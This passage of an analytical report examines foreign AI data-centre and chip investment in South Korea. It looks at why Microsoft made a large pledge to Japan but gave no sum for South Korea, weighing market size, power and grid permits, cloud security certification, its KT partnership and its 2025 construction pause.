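Newsway also reported an agreement between Anthropic and SK Telecom, again without giving a sum. The best-documented investment between the two is the $100 million that SK Telecom, the Korean company, put into Anthropic in 2023.

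Two financial investors have made even looser promises. Stock Farm Road, an American investment firm, signed a memorandum in February 2025 for a data centre of up to 3 gigawatts (GW) in South Jeolla province, at a cost of up to $35 billion. That is nearly four times AWS's two pledges combined, but Stock Farm Road has no cloud business, and it is unclear whether construction has begun. In September 2025 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, signed a memorandum with the government on making South Korea a regional AI hub, but did not commit to a figure.

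### Nvidia's GPUs

At the Gyeongju summit, Nvidia promised South Korea more than 260,000 GPUs by about 2030. Naver was to get 60,000, and Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the government up to 50,000 each. Korean newspapers estimated that the GPUs were worth up to 14 trillion won, or about $10 billion.

The Korean purchase of Nvidia chips has the same headline figure as Microsoft's $10 billion pledge to Japan, but the Korean buyers are paying Nvidia. They gained a place in the queue, which was valuable when every large AI company wanted the same chips.

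The 260,000 GPUs Nvidia has promised will need a lot of electricity. Samil PwC's *AI는 보이는 것보다 크다* (2026), an industry report by a Korean accounting firm, puts the power use of one cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 120 to 140 kilowatts. Each cabinet holds 72 GPUs, so the full number would fill about 3,600 cabinets and draw between 430 and 510 MW. 손's *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?* (2026) gives the capacity of all data centres in South Korea in 2024 as just over 2 GW, so the GPUs would take up between a fifth and a quarter of that.

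Nvidia is also working with Naver on what the two call AI factories. Samil PwC reports plans for 55 MW in 2027 and 200 MW in 2028, centred on Naver's data centre in Sejong. It is unclear whether Nvidia will invest in the factories or only sell the chips.

| Announced | Company | What it promised | Kind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock Farm Road | Up to $35 billion | Memorandum | Unclear |
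| June 2025 | AWS, with SK | $4 billion from AWS | Capital spending | Under construction |
| September 2025 | BlackRock | No sum | Memorandum | Unclear |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with Samsung and SK | Chip purchases and possible data centres | Letters of intent | Still in talks |
| October 2025 | AWS | $5 billion by 2031 | Capital spending | Planned |
| October 2025 | Nvidia | More than 260,000 GPUs | Sale of chips | Due by about 2030 |
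| By November 2026 | Anthropic, with SK Telecom | No sum | Agreement | Signed |

AWS's $9 billion is the only capital spending that a foreign company has clearly promised to make in South Korea. Google has sold cloud computing from Seoul since 2020. Like Microsoft, it runs services in the country but seems to have given no recent figure for its total investment there.

### What Korean companies are building

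Foreign money is a small part of what South Korea expects to spend. On 29 June 2026 the government presented an $880 billion plan for chips, robots and data centres, according to Dina's *South Korea AI investment* (2026). Most of the money is for chips. *Asia & Emerging Countries Legal Update* (2026), a bulletin from the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, lists 800 trillion won for memory plants and related industry in the southwest alone. It also covers the plan's support schemes and its rules for foreign investors.

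The data-centre part aims for 18.4 GW by 2035, about nine times 2024 capacity. This is probably too optimistic. 김 (2026) reported in *데이터센터 18.4GW 짓는다는 정부… “수요 절반은 뻥튀기”* that experts saw no confirmed demand for most of the projects. Developers have good reasons to ask for more power than they need, since a site with a grid connection is worth much more than one without.

Some of the projects are real, however. On 28 November GS Group, a Korean conglomerate, broke ground on a 1.2 GW data centre in Donghae, on the east coast, with President Lee in attendance. It should be fully running in 2029, and GS plans to double it later, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export growth* (2026). The first phase would be more than ten times the size of the Ulsan project. GS chose the area because it has many power stations. If GS fills the building, a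 Korean company will have built the largest new AI data centre in South Korea, though foreign companies may well rent space in it.

### Explanations for Microsoft's choice

Microsoft does not seem to have explained publicly why it made no large pledge to South Korea. Most explanations come from people discussing data centres or cloud computing in general, so applying them to Microsoft takes some guesswork.

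#### Market size

Brad Smith came closest to offering this explanation when he told Bloomberg that Microsoft builds where it sees "clear demand". Japan has more than twice South Korea's population and GDP, so it presumably has more customers. The experts who doubt there is enough demand for 18.4 GW could be read as supporting him.

South Korea's market is smaller than Japan's, which could explain a smaller pledge but not why Microsoft announced none. AWS's pledge was roughly in proportion to the size of South Korea's economy, and Microsoft has promised billions to Singapore and Malaysia, whose economies are much smaller. Weak demand also seems an unlikely explanation, since Microsoft's Korean head forecast in March that AI spending in the country would reach about $50 billion by 2032.

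#### Electricity and grid permits

In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's biggest problem was electricity, and that it could end up with warehouses full of chips it could not plug in. Asia Business Daily's *Even an Oversupply of GPUs Is Useless Without Power* used his remarks to introduce South Korea's plan to spend 72.8 trillion won on its grid over 15 years. The plan would increase the length of transmission lines by 72% and the number of substations by 43%, so the government evidently considers the present grid too small.

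Large new users of electricity in South Korea have to pass a grid impact assessment, which scores a project on how much strain it would put on the network. In November 2026 the climate and energy ministry raised the pass mark for data centres in the Seoul area from 70 points to 75. It wants companies to build elsewhere because supplying the many data centres clustered around the capital would require new lines and substations. The new mark also applies to developers still awaiting an assessment result. Data-centre companies objected that it was unfair to single out one industry, according to the Electronic Times' *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* (2026).

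This rule cannot explain what Microsoft did in April, because the rule came seven months later. It also affects AWS more than Microsoft. The pass mark stays at 70 outside the Seoul area, Edaily reported, and Microsoft's data centres are in Busan, while AWS promised its $5 billion to Incheon and Gyeonggi, which are in the Seoul area.

Busan also has power problems. Microsoft's buildings are in Gangseo, in western Busan, where developers have announced many of the new data centres. Yearly electricity demand in Gangseo and neighbouring Saha could rise from about 4,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024 to more than 14,000 by 2030, according to city forecasts cited in Breezeinflow's *Busan Plans Two New AI Data Centers by 2029*. That increase equals an average load of about 1.1 GW. A new substation planned for 2027 would supply roughly 1 GW, which would not cover the increase even at full capacity all year.

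To try to solve this, the city secured an agreement on 11 August for 300 MW for Eco Delta City, a development in the same part of Busan, according to Breezeinflow's *Busan secures 300MW for Eco Delta City*. Companies that qualify for the development's special zone pay no corporate tax for five years and half the normal rate for two more (Breezeinflow's *Busan AI Data Centers Bring Big Investment*). It is unclear whether a third Microsoft data centre would qualify, but the city clearly wants more of them.

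Electricity problems may therefore have slowed Microsoft down in Busan, but they are a poor explanation for its choice of Japan, where power is expensive and land is scarce. AWS avoided them in Ulsan by building near a gas-fired power station owned by an SK company.

#### Security certification

Cloud providers need a certificate under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) to sell to public bodies in South Korea. For years, the rules required them to keep government data on physically separate machines, which the big American companies were unwilling to do for one country. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, wrote that Korean providers kept their influence only in the public sector, thanks to rules that excluded foreign ones. American trade officials similarly complained that the rules shut out foreign providers.

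In 2023 the government divided the certificate into three levels and relaxed the lowest, which covers systems without personal data. Providers can now use software to separate the data in these systems. Microsoft received the lowest-level certificate in December 2024, and Google and AWS followed in early 2025, so Microsoft had an advantage if certification determined who invested.

Korean providers still host most of the more sensitive systems. In Japan, by contrast, Microsoft supplies the Government Cloud, and any city can put its tax records on Azure. This is an advantage for Japan and may well have made Microsoft's plans there larger. But AWS faces the same restrictions in South Korea and still promised $9 billion.

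#### Reliance on KT

The KT partnership is the only explanation specific to Microsoft. If KT supplies the buildings and finds the customers, Microsoft can grow in South Korea without spending much on construction or announcing anything.

Shin Min-soo, a business professor at Hanyang University, made part of this argument. He told Bizhankook that KT turned to selling other companies' services possibly because it had concluded that it could no longer survive as a cloud provider in its own right. The conclusion about Microsoft's spending is an inference from his explanation of KT's decision.

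In July 2026, KT announced 18 trillion won of investment over five years, including 6 trillion won (a little over $4 billion) for AI data centres and subsea cables, according to *KTCorporation Declares Itself an ‘AX Platform Company’* (Yun, 2026). The 6 trillion won is, by coincidence, close to the $4.4 billion South Korea would have received if Microsoft had pledged in proportion to GDP. Some of the new data-centre space may hold Microsoft's servers, though KT also has other partners to accommodate.

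A company with a local partner can still announce an investment total. AWS did so in South Korea, where it is working with SK, and Microsoft did so in Japan, where it plans to use SoftBank's and Sakura's GPUs. Microsoft's partnership with KT probably explains why part of its Korean growth appears in KT's accounts, but not why Microsoft has never published a total for its own spending in South Korea.

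#### Microsoft's pause in 2025

A less discussed possible explanation is that Microsoft temporarily halted data-centre construction in early 2025. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, ordered the halt because she feared overinvestment, according to *MS, 2032년까지 데이터센터 용량 3배↑…AI·클라우드 수요 대응* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article based on Bloomberg's reporting. AWS was negotiating the Ulsan deal at about that time.

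The pause would help explain why AWS moved first in South Korea and why Busan's third data centre has taken so long, though no source links the pause to South Korea. It explains a delay at most, because Microsoft was making large pledges again by the end of 2025, when it promised India $17.5 billion.

Microsoft may simply have had more reason to make an announcement in Japan. Unlike in South Korea, it had a two-year pledge about to expire there, a new prime minister to meet, and an arrangement with SoftBank and Sakura to present.

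### Microsoft in South Korea after April

On 6 April 2026, three days after the Japanese announcement, Microsoft and the city of Busan opened a laboratory where students practise running servers and networks. Busan Metropolitan City (2026) described it as a step from training to internships and jobs. Such programmes help their trainees but are small. Six trainees from the first group had begun internships at Microsoft's Busan data centre in January. *부산시·마이크로소프트, ‘데이터센터 아카데미’ 2기 수료생 배출* (박, 2026) reports that a second class graduated on 16 September.

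The third Busan data centre matters more. In November 2026, Newsway listed it among the projects that foreign companies were pursuing, and said the main thing to watch was whether the companies would start building, given the power and permits they needed.

Microsoft's plan for a third Busan data centre long predates its pledge to Japan. When the company opened its second centre there in September 2024, the city was already arranging a site for the third, according to Asia Business Daily's *Microsoft Completes Second Busan Data Center*. Two years later, Microsoft had still not announced an investment sum or opening date. If it announces both, South Korea will have a plan comparable to Japan's, though probably much smaller. The entire Ulsan project costs about half of what Microsoft pledged to Japan.

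### Microsoft's plans elsewhere

In September Bloomberg reported that Microsoft planned to expand its data centres worldwide from about 12 GW to 38 GW by 2032. According to 김, only 2 GW of the present capacity is for AI chips, and that would grow to about 12.7 GW, a third of the new total.

The plan requires about 4.3 GW of new capacity a year, roughly twice the total capacity of South Korea's data centres in 2024. If 1% of the expansion went to South Korea, the country would gain 260 MW, more than two and a half times the capacity of the Ulsan project.

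Microsoft needs the space because it ran short of capacity for some of its services after the 2025 pause. The Chinese shopping platform Temu could not get enough Azure capacity where it wanted it and signed a large contract with Oracle instead. Microsoft's GitHub rented servers from AWS after an outage of about eight hours. Microsoft also limited playing time on its Xbox cloud service.

Money is less of a constraint for Microsoft, which planned $50 billion of capital spending for July to September 2026 alone, about a third of what it spent in the whole previous financial year. It also wants to sign data-centre leases for 25 years instead of 15, which would spread the cost and lower its yearly capital spending. The data-centre part of its contract with KT runs for 15 years.

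Over the same autumn Microsoft announced expansions in several other places:

- In the Middle East, the pledge of more than $10 billion by 2030 that Edaily reported averages at least $2.3 billion a year, close to the Japanese rate.
- In Taiwan, it is going from two data centres to four. The head of Microsoft Taiwan said demand for AI computing would exceed supply for another two or three years, and that power, space and cooling were now as much of a problem as chips (香港中通社's *算力供不應求 微軟台灣資料中心增至4座* (2026)).
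- In Malaysia, it announced a second cloud region on 4 November, in Johor Bahru, just across the water from Singapore (Xinhua's *Microsoft expands Malaysia cloud infrastructure* (2026)). The region should become Microsoft's largest in Southeast Asia, according to Rojas (2026), in *Microsoft plans second Malaysia cloud region in Johor Bahru*.

Taiwan, which has a large chip industry, is the most interesting of these for South Korea. Microsoft is doubling its data centres there despite Taiwan's smaller economy and strained power supply. As in Busan, the company seems to have announced the buildings without giving a new dollar total, so the lack of a headline figure is only weak evidence that Microsoft has lost interest in a place.

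### Progress in Japan

As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not seem to have published the missing details of its Japanese pledge or the amount spent so far. The publicly known steps were that Sakura had ordered servers and SoftBank was planning a GPU service. Neither company appears to have announced that Azure customers can use its GPUs.

If Microsoft were spending the $10 billion evenly from April 2026, it would have spent about $1.8 billion by December 2026. The real figure is probably lower, since the most expensive equipment comes last. Eight months of little news is normal for a project of this kind and doesn't suggest that Microsoft is backing out.
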